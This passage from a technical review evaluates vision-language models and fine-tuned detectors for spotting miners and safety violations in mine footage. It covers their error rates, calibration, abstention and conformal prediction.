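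Wang and colleagues call the masks "quantitatively comparable to human annotation", but an average overlap of 0.446 does not support that. They also describe the original LISA's results as "negligible" without giving figures. The comparison is still useful as a warning about general models underground, since LISA fails where MineLISA succeeds in the pictures they chose. They reported scores for the best training setting they tried, apparently selected on the same validation images, so the scores may be slightly too high.

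MineLISA's masks help operators spot some errors. For example, it sometimes confuses thick cables with pipes in low light, and an operator can see that the outline is on a cable. But the training examples all followed the pattern "Please segment the [object] in this image", which presupposes that the object is there, and had a mask as the answer. When the object is absent, the scoring rule gives an overlap of 1 for drawing no mask and 0 for drawing one. The researchers do not report these cases separately, so we don't know how often MineLISA outlines a person in an empty roadway.

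### Fluent explanations and attention maps

Many general VLMs can explain their answers, and an operator may find "I can see a helmet above the rear wheel" more convincing than a bare "yes". This is risky because models can invent such details. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked models about images it had not supplied, and they described visual details that would justify their answers. These descriptions were not noticeably different from those written with a real image. Even correct answers came with invented details. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had learned patterns in the test itself.

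A vision-language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, so it may mention a helmet because one would fit the answer, even if the image doesn't show one. The explanation can still help because it names something a person can check in the image.

An attention map colours an image according to how much weight the model gave each patch when it produced a word. Because the encoder mixes information between patches, a bright spot over the miner does not prove that the miner's pixels determined the answer, and the model may still have used those pixels if the bright spot is over the loader instead.

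Rohrbach and colleagues' work provides some indirect evidence. When they replaced a captioning model's attention mechanism with a plain average over all image regions, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 10.8% to 14.2%. When they also removed the detailed features of each region, it rose to 25.7%. The detailed features therefore reduced invented objects much more than the attention mechanism did. Today's VLMs are built differently, so the proportions may not carry over. A more direct check is to cover the area that the map highlights and ask the question again.

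## Missed people and misread behaviour in mine footage

Two research teams have counted the errors that VLMs make on footage from working mines. Essien and Frimpong tested whether detectors find the miners in single pictures. In the first MonitorVLM study, Wu and colleagues tested whether a model can detect from three frames that somebody is breaking a safety rule. In both studies, models trained on the mine footage missed far fewer cases than models that had never trained on it.

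### Finding miners with and without local training

Essien and Frimpong used a public dataset of 70,948 pictures of drilling work in underground coal mines. Zhou, Dong and colleagues built it from photographs taken with intrinsically safe law-enforcement recorders, portable cameras that inspectors often wear (*A dataset of drilling site object detection in underground coal mines*, 2024). The benchmark is meant to help autonomous haulage vehicles avoid people, but pictures from portable cameras may differ from those taken by vehicle or fixed surveillance cameras.

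Essien and Frimpong removed every picture without a labelled miner, which left 31,396. They trained the YOLO models on 25,117 of these, tuned settings on 3,140 and tested on the remaining 3,139, which show 3,408 miners. Neighbouring pictures in a sequence can be almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of training pictures in the test set. Essien and Frimpong avoided this by sorting the pictures into 244 groups by sequence and origin, and keeping each group in a single set. The test pictures still show the same kind of work as the training pictures.

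| Detector | Fine-tuned on the dataset | Precision | Recall | AP at IoU 0.50 | AP at IoU 0.50 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26s | Yes | 86.6% | 86.6% | 0.914 | 0.456 |
| YOLO11s | Yes | 85.6% | 87.2% | 0.905 | 0.435 |
| YOLOv8s | Yes | 84.1% | 87.9% | 0.879 | 0.420 |
| YOLOv9s | Yes | 83.7% | 85.3% | 0.890 | 0.428 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 60.2% | 50.3% | 0.511 | 0.183 |
| OWLv2 | No | 57.6% | 39.0% | 0.425 | 0.149 |
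| YOLO-World | No | 49.0% | 38.4% | 0.340 | 0.114 |
| OWL-ViT | No | 33.6% | 30.3% | 0.248 | 0.087 |

Grounding DINO, the best of the zero-shot detectors, missed about 1,690 of the 3,408 miners and drew about 1,130 boxes that matched nobody. YOLO26s missed about 460 and drew about 460 false boxes.

In some of its misses, Grounding DINO may have found the target but drawn the box differently from the annotators. The fine-tuned models could learn the annotators' habits, such as whether the box around a half-hidden miner includes the hidden legs. A prompted detector is not trained on the annotators' boxes, and a box that overlaps theirs too little counts as a miss. Essien and Frimpong found localisation errors in Grounding DINO's example pictures, but the recall figures do not separate these cases from complete misses.

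Essien and Frimpong also chose each prompted detector's threshold to maximise F1. With a lower threshold, a detector would find more miners but draw more false boxes. The choice of threshold cannot explain most of the gap, because the gap is similar in average precision (AP), which covers the whole range of thresholds. Different prompts might also help. The team used one set of words for "miner" throughout and plans to test others.

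The gap also appears outside mines. Essien and Frimpong cite a comparison by Robicheaux and colleagues across 100 kinds of imagery, which found that zero-shot models generally did worse than fine-tuned ones and struggled with unusual material such as medical scans. But on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, Madan and colleagues found that zero-shot Grounding DINO beat several detectors trained on a few examples. For these models, footage of underground drilling is probably closer to medical scans than to everyday photographs.

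### Light, occlusion and apparent size

Essien and Frimpong also broke down recall by image condition and by the miner's size in the image. The table shows the results for two fine-tuned detectors and the two best zero-shot ones.

| Recall | YOLO26s | YOLOv8s | Grounding DINO | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright scenes | 80.2% | 74.6% | 57.9% | 62.6% |
| Medium brightness | 89.9% | 85.9% | 44.5% | 42.0% |
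| Dark scenes | 93.9% | 94.5% | 53.6% | 30.2% |
| Blurred | 92.9% | 89.9% | 48.2% | 32.1% |
| Not blurred | 87.8% | 86.9% | 52.8% | 47.1% |
| Occluded miners | 92.0% | 89.9% | 38.6% | 29.5% |
| Unobstructed miners | 89.4% | 87.5% | 59.6% | 46.6% |
| Smallest third | 86.4% | 83.6% | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| Middle third | 93.9% | 91.5% | 61.4% | 39.1% |
| Largest third | 91.3% | 90.5% | 51.1% | 46.7% |

All four fine-tuned detectors did worst in bright scenes and best in dark ones, so darkness alone does not explain their errors. One possible reason is that the dataset has few bright scenes. The zero-shot detectors' overall recall is consistent with their recall at each light level only if about 12% of the test miners are in bright scenes, 42% in medium ones and 46% in dark ones. If the training pictures are similar, the YOLO models were trained on far more miners in dark scenes than in bright ones.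 Strong lamps and glare can also wipe out detail.

OWLv2 shows the opposite pattern. Its recall fell from 63% in bright scenes to 30% in dark ones, as we might expect of a model trained on ordinary photographs. Grounding DINO's recall was lowest at medium brightness, which fits neither explanation. The conditions overlap, since a bright scene may also contain more people who are distant or hidden, and Essien and Frimpong do not attribute the differences to any single factor.

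Occlusion produced the largest gap between the two kinds of detector. YOLO26s found 92% of the partly hidden miners and Grounding DINO found 39%. Every fine-tuned detector found slightly more of the partly hidden miners than of the unobstructed ones. A plausible explanation is that the occluded miners in this dataset often stand at the drill, so the detectors learn where to expect them. That would help little in detecting someone half hidden behind a parked loader.

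All eight detectors did worst on the third of miners who appeared smallest in the image, and OWL-ViT found only 17% of them. Essien and Frimpong divided the miners into thirds by bounding-box area and didn't measure distances, so we can't work out the distance in metres at which a detector stops being useful.

The YOLO26s figures in this breakdown don't match its overall recall. The three size groups contain 1,136 miners each, so their average recall should equal the overall recall. It does for Grounding DINO, at 50%, but for YOLO26s the average is 90.5% and the overall recall is 86.6%. The team probably used a lower confidence threshold for the YOLO models in the breakdown, which would also have produced more false boxes. The difference of about 4 points is small next to the 53-point gap for occluded miners.

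The benchmark left out empty roadways and scored each picture separately. On video, a detector may find a miner it missed in an earlier frame, but a miner behind a machine may stay hidden for many frames, so the extra frames help less than the recall for one picture might suggest.

### Other detectors trained on mine pictures

Results from other mine datasets are similar. *YOLO-SCC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small detector on 3,629 pictures from two public collections. On 550 test pictures showing 854 people, the detector reached 88.8% precision and 82.2% recall.

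The model it was based on, YOLO26n, had a recall of 81.3%, so the improvement amounts to about eight more people found out of 854. Most of the gain was in precision, which rose by 6.1 points, and in the placement of boxes. Two older detectors in the same comparison found more people, with recalls of 84.0% for YOLOv8n and 89.7% for the slower Faster R-CNN.

YOLO-SCC adds three components to the base model. Each one, added alone, raised precision but lowered recall, in the worst case from 81.3% to 74.4%. A mine that compared these versions by precision would have chosen one that misses more people.

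The team's examples of missed miners show overexposed patches, a very small figure in dust, and a figure that barely differs from a dark wall. Every picture contains at least one person, as in Essien and Frimpong's benchmark. The team also split the pictures at random, which may have made the scores too high.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DLR-YOLO*, used their own pictures from one coal mine in Henan, China. Their detector reached 93.9% precision and 89.7% recall across miners, helmets, towlines and support plates. They report "no obvious missed or false detections" in the difficult example scenes they inspected, but 89.7% recall means the detector missed about one object in ten over the whole test set. A supplier's selected examples can therefore be misleading even when they are genuine.

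Local training also works for thermal images, which general VLMs handle poorly. Essien and Frimpong cite a YOLOv4 detector that reached an average precision of 96.25% after being adapted to thermal images of mine workers.

### Reading behaviour with MonitorVLM

Finding a miner is often not enough, because a safety rule may depend on what the miner is doing. MonitorVLM covers 40 rules, mostly from China's safety standard for metal and non-metal mines. They include wearing a helmet, not smoking, staying out of the area a machine's boom sweeps, and not working in a raised loader bucket unless the rules allow it. The list does not include fire, gas or rock falls.

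Wu and colleagues collected footage from more than 77 cameras in 23 areas of one mining site, on the surface and underground. Each sample consists of three frames taken one second apart. Using three frames instead of one raised recall by 7.7 percentage points, because a single frame often cannot show whether a conveyor is running or a person is jumping down from a platform.

#### Machine-written labels

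A general VLM, Qwen-VL-Max, drafted the training answers. Each draft described the scene, assessed it against the rules and gave a verdict. Four certified safety experts then compared the drafts with the frames. When one expert corrected a draft, another checked the correction. The experts corrected 30.66% of the drafts, including one in which the model had mistaken smoking for using a mobile phone.

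This figure includes experts' corrections to faulty descriptions as well as wrong verdicts, so it is not the model's miss rate. It is still a good reason not to train a safety system on unchecked machine-written labels. Even checked labels may contain errors, because a reviewer who starts from a fluent draft can overlook a mistake they would not have made on their own.

#### Where the improvement came from

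The test set contains 2,055 samples, of which 1,422 show a violation and 633 do not. Wu and colleagues kept the test videos separate from the training videos, but both come from the same site. They have revised the paper since its first release, so older summaries may give different scores.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 76.4% | 59.1% |
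| GPT-4o | 77.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without fine-tuning | 73.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, fine-tuned on 3,085 original samples | 79.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, fine-tuned on all 9,255 samples | 89.5% | 82.0% |
| Full MonitorVLM system | 93.1% | 89.6% |

Fine-tuning on the original samples raised recall by only 4 points. Most of the improvement came after the team added altered copies of those samples. For some copies, they mirrored the frames, darkened them by 20% to 50% or masked parts of them. For others, they added boxes that an open-vocabulary detector had drawn around workers, helmets and safety belts. The larger dataset also meant more training steps, so some of the gain may have come from longer training rather than more varied data.

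GPT-4o's recall was 28 points below that of the full system. The fine-tuned model alone scored about 21 points higher than GPT-4o, and two additional modules, which the team did not give to GPT-4o, added about 8 more. Recall also depended on model size, and a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters instead of 72 billion reached only 68.4%.

Nearly all of the gain from the modules came from the "behaviour magnifier". It detects workers in the first frame, crops them out, doubles their size and sharpens them with Real-ESRGAN, a super-resolution network. This raised precision by 3.6 points and recall by 7.3. Ordinary enlargement also improved accuracy even though it adds no detail, while cropping alone did not. So part of the problem was probably that small figures covered too few of the encoder's patches.

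Real-ESRGAN helped more than ordinary enlargement, but Wu and colleagues warn that it may reconstruct helmets, phones or harnesses misleadingly. They leave the second and third frames unaltered to reduce this risk, but acknowledge that it remains. The magnifier also doesn't help when its detector misses a worker.

The other module, the "clause filter", passes only the five most relevant rules to the VLM, which saves time. If the filter leaves out the rule that somebody is breaking, the VLM cannot report the violation. In the team's test with 40 rules, the five that the filter passed always included the right one. When it passed only three, the system's recall fell to 70.6%. When the team expanded the list to 400 rules, the filter left out the right one in 5.2% of cases.

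#### The errors behind the scores

The full system produced these results on the 2,055 samples:

| | System named the right violation | System did not |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in the sample | 1,274 true positives | 148 false negatives |

| | System reported a violation | System reported none |
|---|---|---|
| No violation in the sample | 95 false positives | 538 true negatives |

Recall is 1,274/1,422, or 89.6%, and precision is 1,274/1,369, or 93.1%. The false-alarm rate is 95/633, or 15%. Precision is high because violations make up 69% of the test set. It would be much lower in ordinary footage, where violations are rare.

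The 148 false negatives include violations that the system reported under the wrong rule. An operator would still have received an alert for these, so the system overlooked fewer than 148 violations completely. But the team did not count these wrong reports as false positives. If it had, precision would have been between 84.0% and 93.1%, depending on how many there were.

Wu and colleagues then sorted all 243 errors by cause. They attributed 42.8% to poor or harsh lighting, 25.1% to the camera's distance or angle, 23.5% to heavy occlusion and 8.6% to overlapping workers. In shadow or glare, the system missed helmets and safety belts. It also mistook headlamps and other light sources for electronic devices, which could make it falsely report phone use.

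The 42.8% is a share of the errors, about 104 of them, and not an error rate. To calculate that rate, we would need to know how much of the test footage was badly lit. If it was 20%, the system was wrong in 25% of the badly lit samples and 8% of the others. If it was 60%, the system was wrong in 8% of the badly lit samples and 17% of the others, so bad lighting would not have been the main problem. The four shares add up to 100%, which leaves no category for mistakes on clear pictures, so some of the errors may have had causes other than the visual difficulty the team noticed in the frame.

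#### Too slow for a warning

The full system took 17.6 seconds to process one sample on eight H100 processors, which are expensive data-centre chips, and 75.7 seconds on eight cheaper A40 processors. A loader travelling at 10 kilometres per hour covers about 49 metres in 17.6 seconds, so this offline system could not warn somebody in the loader's path.

Processing many samples together is more efficient. With 60 samples at once, the H100 processors handled 2.56 per second, enough to check every three-second window from about seven cameras. But each result took 23.5 seconds to arrive.

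### General models from 2026

In the MonitorVLM-v2 study, Wu and colleagues tested three newer general VLMs on footage from an underground mine. Of the 862 test events, 732 violate one of 35 rules and 130 violate none. As in the first study, a model had to name the exact rule. The general models ran zero-shot, while MonitorVLM-v2 had been trained on 13,079 events from the same mine.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Non-violations wrongly flagged |
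|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 57.2% | about 60 of 130 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.5% | 24.6% | about 33 of 130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 31.9% | unclear |
| MonitorVLM-v2 | 87.9% | 74.7% | 75 of 130 |

The last column for Claude and GPT-5.2 follows from their other scores. For Gemini, the published precision and accuracy imply different numbers.

MonitorVLM-v2 found the most violations, despite having only 2 billion parameters. But it also flagged 58% of the events without a violation. Its precision was still 87.9% because the test contains so few of these events. Some of the false alarms came with the second stage of training, which rewards the right rule and penalises wrong ones. That stage raised recall from 58.1% to 74.7%. Precision fell only from 93.3% to 87.9%, but the number of false alarms at least doubled, from fewer than 40 to 75.

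The 130 events may have been unusually difficult, so the false-alarm rate in normal operation could be much lower. The four-month trial does not show whether it is. Its audit lists seven incorrect identifications, and there were also seven violations that only the inspectors caught. These may be the same seven cases, which would mean the audit counted missed violations but not the alerts that reviewers rejected.

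In the trial, MonitorVLM-v2 correctly identified all 18 cases of mobile phone use and all 12 missing helmets. Its errors involved people on stairs not holding the handrail, people climbing low railings, vehicles moving with a door open, and work near a conveyor. Recognising these violations depends on seeing small movements or judging depth, and the camera was often far away.

GPT-5.2's recall of 25% is much lower than the 61% that the older GPT-4o scored in the first study, but GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be that much worse at reading pictures. The two tests used different footage, rules and answer formats, and a general model's score can depend heavily on how the prompt asks it to choose a rule. Wu and colleagues treat the general models' scores as a diagnostic baseline and do not use them to claim that their own system is superior.

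None of these is among the strongest general models available in December 2026, and no published mine test covers the strongest ones. The older scores don't show how a newer model would perform. It might find far more violations without local training, or it might fail on the same distant and badly lit figures. A mine would have to test the exact model and prompt it intends to use.

### Whether the gains carry over to another mine

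Fine-tuning closed much of the gap in both main studies. YOLO-SCC and DLR-YOLO also reached high recall on other pictures, so collecting, labelling and training on local footage seems to work in more than one place.

More local examples can also improve a model that has already been trained. Before the MonitorVLM-v2 trial, inspectors corrected 500 samples from the mine in each of four rounds, and the team added them to the training data. Accuracy rose from 69.8% to 77.2%, while a version without the new samples stayed at 69.9%.

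However, neither main study tested a trained model at a different mine. A detector may have learned the colour of one company's overalls, the shape of its drills or the places where its miners usually stand. It could lose much of its advantage at a site where these differ, or at the same site after the lamps or cameras change. Wu and colleagues state that MonitorVLM's performance at other sites is unverified. Both Essien and Frimpong, and Cai and colleagues, say the same about their own results.

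YOLO-SCC could have run a partial test by training on one of its two public collections and testing on the other, but it mixed them before splitting the data into training and test sets.

This problem affects zero-shot scores less, because the detector was not trained on footage from the test site. Grounding DINO might do about as well at another coal mine as it did in the benchmark. But a detector that finds half of the miners is too unreliable to protect them. An operator can still use it immediately to find objects that nobody has labelled, for example to search recorded footage for a lost tool.

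Mines also have few pictures of fires, roof falls or injured people for local training. Fine-tuned models reach high recall on everyday scenes, but that is weak evidence that they would recognise such emergencies.

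## Confidence, and when a model should say that it cannot see

The systems in the mine tests could report a hazard or report nothing, so a black frame would most likely count as safe. A monitoring system should instead have three possible outputs:

- **Hazard:** the image contains evidence of a hazard.
- **No hazard found:** the image is clear enough to show the hazard, and the model did not find it.
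- **Cannot judge:** the image might not show the hazard even if it were there.

The system should decide separately for each question whether to report "cannot judge". If a smoky frame shows flames clearly but not whether someone is lying behind them, the system should raise the fire alarm and report that it cannot judge whether people are present. A system that relies on an ordinary camera should always report "cannot judge" for methane.

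### A dust-covered lens

Suppose dust slowly covers the lens of a camera above a junction. On Monday a detector gives a miner there a score of 0.62, well above its threshold of 0.30. On Thursday the score is 0.33, and on Friday it is 0.21, so the detector draws no box. A system that can only output "hazard" or "no hazard" then reports "no hazard", just as it does when the junction is empty. Its record may even seem to improve, because a camera with a covered lens raises no false alarms.

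A "cannot judge" answer should therefore raise a fault and never count as safe. Fire-detection standards already require something similar. FM Approvals' *Examination Standard for Video Image Fire Detectors for Automatic Fire Alarm Signaling* (2023) requires a trouble signal when the image loses contrast or clarity. FIA's *Video Fire Detectors and Detection Systems* (2021), a guide from a British trade association, describes an international test in which testers dirty the lens until the detector signals a fault. They also check that its sensitivity just before that point has not changed by more than a factor of 1.6. Without this check, a dirty lens could hide a fire without triggering the fault signal.

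### What calibration measures

A system could also output "cannot judge" whenever the model's confidence is low. That works only if confidence falls when the model is likely to be wrong.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

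ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model's answers fall into two bins. The first has 80 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 72 (90%) are correct. The second has 20 answers with an average confidence of 60%, and 8 (40%) are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.08.

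A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence does not help identify wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has an ECE of zero, but it is equally confident in its correct and wrong answers. AUROC is a better measure of how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

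Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, found a clear example in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56. The probabilities it assigned to its own words had a worse ECE of 0.053 but a higher AUROC of 0.95.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 food photographs degraded in six ways. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% throughout. In severe low light, it was still 87%, although accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

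Token probabilities worked much better on most of the images, with an AUROC above 0.9 in many conditions. But in severe low light the AUROC fell to 0.62, and its confidence interval included chance. Rescaling the confidence with a setting fitted on clean images increased the expected calibration error (ECE) in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756.

The accuracy figure is uncertain. The follow-up used the same model and the same nominal darkness but measured 60% instead of 22%. The follow-up accepted bare one-word replies as answers, which may explain part of the difference.

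Fog produces the same problem. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, the five models that Fauzan and Surya tested identified the object in the red box only slightly more often than chance, but most remained confident:

| Visibility 7.8 m | Accuracy | Confidence from token probabilities | Stated confidence | Chose "cannot tell" among the objects | Chose "cannot tell" on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
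| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 1% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 68% | 92% | 97% | 1% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | 39% | none given | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 82% | 99% | 92% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 85% | 72% | 95% | 9% |

At a visibility of 2 metres, accuracy was close to guessing, but only SmolVLM2's token-probability confidence had fallen at least halfway to chance. Adding "if the image is too unclear to be sure, give a low number" to the prompt did not help. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence at 2 metres was 96% and its accuracy was 22%.

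Training can reduce the mismatch. *VL-Calibration* (2026) cut the ECE of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that this training did not make stated confidence depend more on the model's visual description, reasoning and answer, and that confidence depended least on the visual description. A low ECE reported by a supplier is therefore weak evidence that the model's confidence will fall when a lens gets dirty.

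Larger models may have more useful token probabilities. In Ferdous's follow-up, the AUROC was 0.80 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for the 7-billion-parameter model, both compressed to 4-bit numbers. Compression lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 1.6 points but lowered its AUROC from 0.95 to 0.80. A mine that compresses a model to fit local hardware should recheck the model's confidence scores as well as its accuracy.

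### Agreement across repeated answers

Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice. If seven of ten answers are "smoke" and three are "steam", the agreement is 70%. This works even when a supplier does not reveal token probabilities, but asking ten times takes ten times the computation.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compares these methods using a score that is 1 when confidence ranks answers perfectly and 0 when it ranks them at random. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B with and without written reasoning before the answer.

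| Source of confidence | Pet breeds, no reasoning | Pet breeds, reasoning | Visual maths, no reasoning | Visual maths, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is correct | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Agreement across ten answers | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

Reasoning makes token probabilities a less reliable measure of confidence because the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning. Once it has written "so the roadway is empty", it gives a final "no" a probability close to 1, whether or not "no" is correct. Welch and colleagues tested this on another set of questions by hiding every mention of the answer in the reasoning, and the score rose from 0.14 to 0.48.

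They recommend agreement for models that reason, and the maths results support this. But telling smoke from steam is probably more like recognising a pet breed. On that task, reasoning halved the score for agreement, and token probabilities without reasoning did much better. Token probabilities are therefore the better starting point for a mine model that answers with a single token.

Agreement between repeated answers also fails as a check when the model is consistently wrong. In dense fog, several of Fauzan and Surya's models gave "no" a probability of about 99% or more. If each of ten repeated answers has a 99% chance of being "no", all ten will be "no" about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

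### Checking the image separately

Ferdous concludes that a system that may encounter severe darkness needs an image-quality check before the model, because a confidence threshold on the model's output is not enough. The check can measure brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels, and compare them with the same measurements from a clean reference image taken by the same camera.

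A fixed camera can also use a target at a known distance. Cleary, in *Video Detection and Monitoring of Smoke Conditions*, tested this idea with an illuminated exit sign 2 metres from a camera, obscured by soot, wood smoke or test dust. A mine could use a black-and-white board. In the haze formula, the difference in brightness between the two halves shrinks in proportion to the transmission t. Suppose the board is 10 metres away and the difference falls to 20% of its clean value. Then:

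β = −ln(0.2) / 10 = 0.16 per metre

visibility = 3.912 / β = about 24 metres

The calculation requires fixed exposure and gain, as in Cleary's setup, because automatic settings could hide the change. It also assumes that the loss comes from dust in the air rather than a film on the lens. The camera needs attention in either case, but a second board at another distance would help to tell them apart, since airborne dust fades the farther board more, while an even film fades both about equally.

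A single board may not reveal a patch of dirt elsewhere on the lens. *SoilingNet* (2019), which detects dirty camera lenses on cars, recommends locating the dirt so that the software can keep using the clean parts of the image. Lighting needs checking too, and a British standard quoted in the FIA's *Video Fire Detection Systems* (2024) treats any lamps installed to help video fire detection as part of the detection system.

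An image-quality check cannot replace the model's own confidence. Even in a sharp picture, the model may misread an unfamiliar machine, or a parked loader may hide someone who is lying down.

### How often models abstain

A model abstains when it reports that the image does not allow a judgement. Models rarely abstain unless the prompt offers that choice. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested eight open and three closed models on ordinary photographs. Half of the questions were impossible to answer from the image. The open models abstained on 11.4% of these unanswerable questions and the closed models on 16.3%.

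When He and Chen asked directly whether each question was answerable, the models correctly identified 78.0% and 94.9% of the unanswerable questions but wrongly rejected 23% and 32% of the answerable ones. A mine that simply adds this check to its prompt may therefore lose much usable footage.

The researchers found that signals inside the model already separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. They trained models to turn these signals into an explicit choice between answering and abstaining. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of correct choices rose from 59% to 89%. Training in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* also reduced unsupported answers, from 65% to 12% in one model and to 7% in another. Those models wrongly declined 3.5% and 1.7% of questions about valid images.

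The type of question also affects how often a model abstains. In Fauzan and Surya's test, four models often chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" when it appeared beside a list of objects, but hardly ever when it appeared beside "yes" and "no". Replacing the option with "I don't know" cut Qwen3-VL-2B's abstentions on the object question from 85% to 53%. SmolVLM2 abstained too often, choosing "cannot tell" for 96% of the clear images.

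Counting is another weak point. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked models questions without supplying an image. Three models never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 about counting. A model asked how many people are in the roadway may therefore give a number even when the video feed has failed.

Partly hidden objects cause similar errors. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) found that some models rarely abstained even when less than 5% of the target was visible, although models generally did well when asked about its visibility.

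A model that abstains often can still be unreliable when it does answer. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), Gemma3 answered "unknown" to 78% of yes/no questions under heavy noise. It answered "yes" to all the others, and 60% of those answers were right. LLaVA never answered "unknown" under the same noise and missed 47% of the cases where "yes" was correct.

### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of frames that a model judges, and risk is the share of those judgements that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites an image classifier by Geifman and El-Yaniv that reached an error rate of 2% by answering for only 60% of images. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five.

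Suppose a mine tests three thresholds on 1,000 frames:

| Threshold | Frames judged | Wrong judgements | Error among judged frames | Frames not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 0 |
| Medium | 800 | 16 | 2% | 200 |
| High | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 400 |

The medium threshold may be a worse compromise than it looks, because overall coverage doesn't show how often the model abstains on a particular hazard. Suppose 50 of the frames come from a roadway filling with smoke, and the model abstains on 45 of them, reports smoke in three and reports "no hazard found" in two. Its coverage of the smoke-filled frames is only 10%, even though its overall coverage is 80%.

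If the system treats unjudged frames as safe, it detects 3 of the 50 frames with smoke, a recall of 6%. If "cannot judge" raises a fault, the system produces an alarm or a fault on 48 of the 50, but it also produces 155 faults on frames without smoke. The error rate is 2% in both cases, so a mine should ask suppliers for coverage and recall on hazardous frames, counting the unjudged ones in the total.

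A threshold chosen on clean images may also fail on poor ones. In the follow-up study, Ferdous set thresholds so that each model answered 90% of the clean images. Under severe glare, the compressed 2-billion-parameter model answered 65% of the images and got 18% of those answers wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 39% of the images in severe low light and made no errors, but that is only 39 answers, so a true error rate of 7% would still be plausible.

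*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) proposes that a model gather more visual evidence before abstaining, which in a mine could mean a closer crop or a second camera. It also describes a stricter way to set the confidence threshold, using an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate. For a single threshold fixed in advance, 300 test answers without an error would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the test answers are representative of those in use.

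### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to "smoke", "spray" and "clear":

1. Engineers collect 99 labelled frames that they did not use for training.
2. For each frame, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high value means that the model did badly.
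3. They sort the values and take number (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new frame, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

If the model gives a new frame a score of 0.94 for "clear", the set contains only "clear". If the scores are 0.48 for "smoke", 0.40 for "spray" and 0.12 for "clear", the set contains "smoke" and "spray", and the system can output "cannot judge".

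The guarantee requires exchangeability, which *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains as meaning that changing the order of the data does not change its joint probability distribution. In practice, the new frame must look like another draw from the same source as the 99 calibration frames. The guarantee still holds if the model is poor, but the prediction sets get larger.

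The guarantee is also an average over all frames. If 1 frame in 1,000 shows a fire, the sets could leave out "fire" every time and lose only 0.1 percentage points of coverage. Engineers can calibrate each hazard separately, but a 99% rate for fire then requires at least 99 fire examples. With fewer, the method has to include "fire" in every set. The examples also need to come from different fires, rather than from many frames of the same one.

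### A fire or a new tunnel

Conformal prediction assumes that calibration and deployment frames are exchangeable, and fires and new tunnels fit that assumption poorly. Calibration frames from normal shifts contain few or no fires, and a new tunnel may have different lamps, walls and machines. A dirty lens also breaks the assumption. If the model gives "clear" a score of 0.95 on a grey image, conformal prediction returns a reassuring set containing only that label.

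Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated three image-text models on photographs for 90% coverage and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Average coverage fell only to about 86%, but it was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the categories and zero for the worst. The results on photographs gave almost no indication of which categories would fail. Raising the target to 99.9% lifted coverage for one model's worst category to just 31% and increased that model's average prediction set to 453 labels.

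The size of the drop may not carry over to a mine system, which has far fewer categories and deals with smoke rather than sketches. But the finding shows that a nearly normal average can hide a complete failure on one category, which in a mine could be fire.

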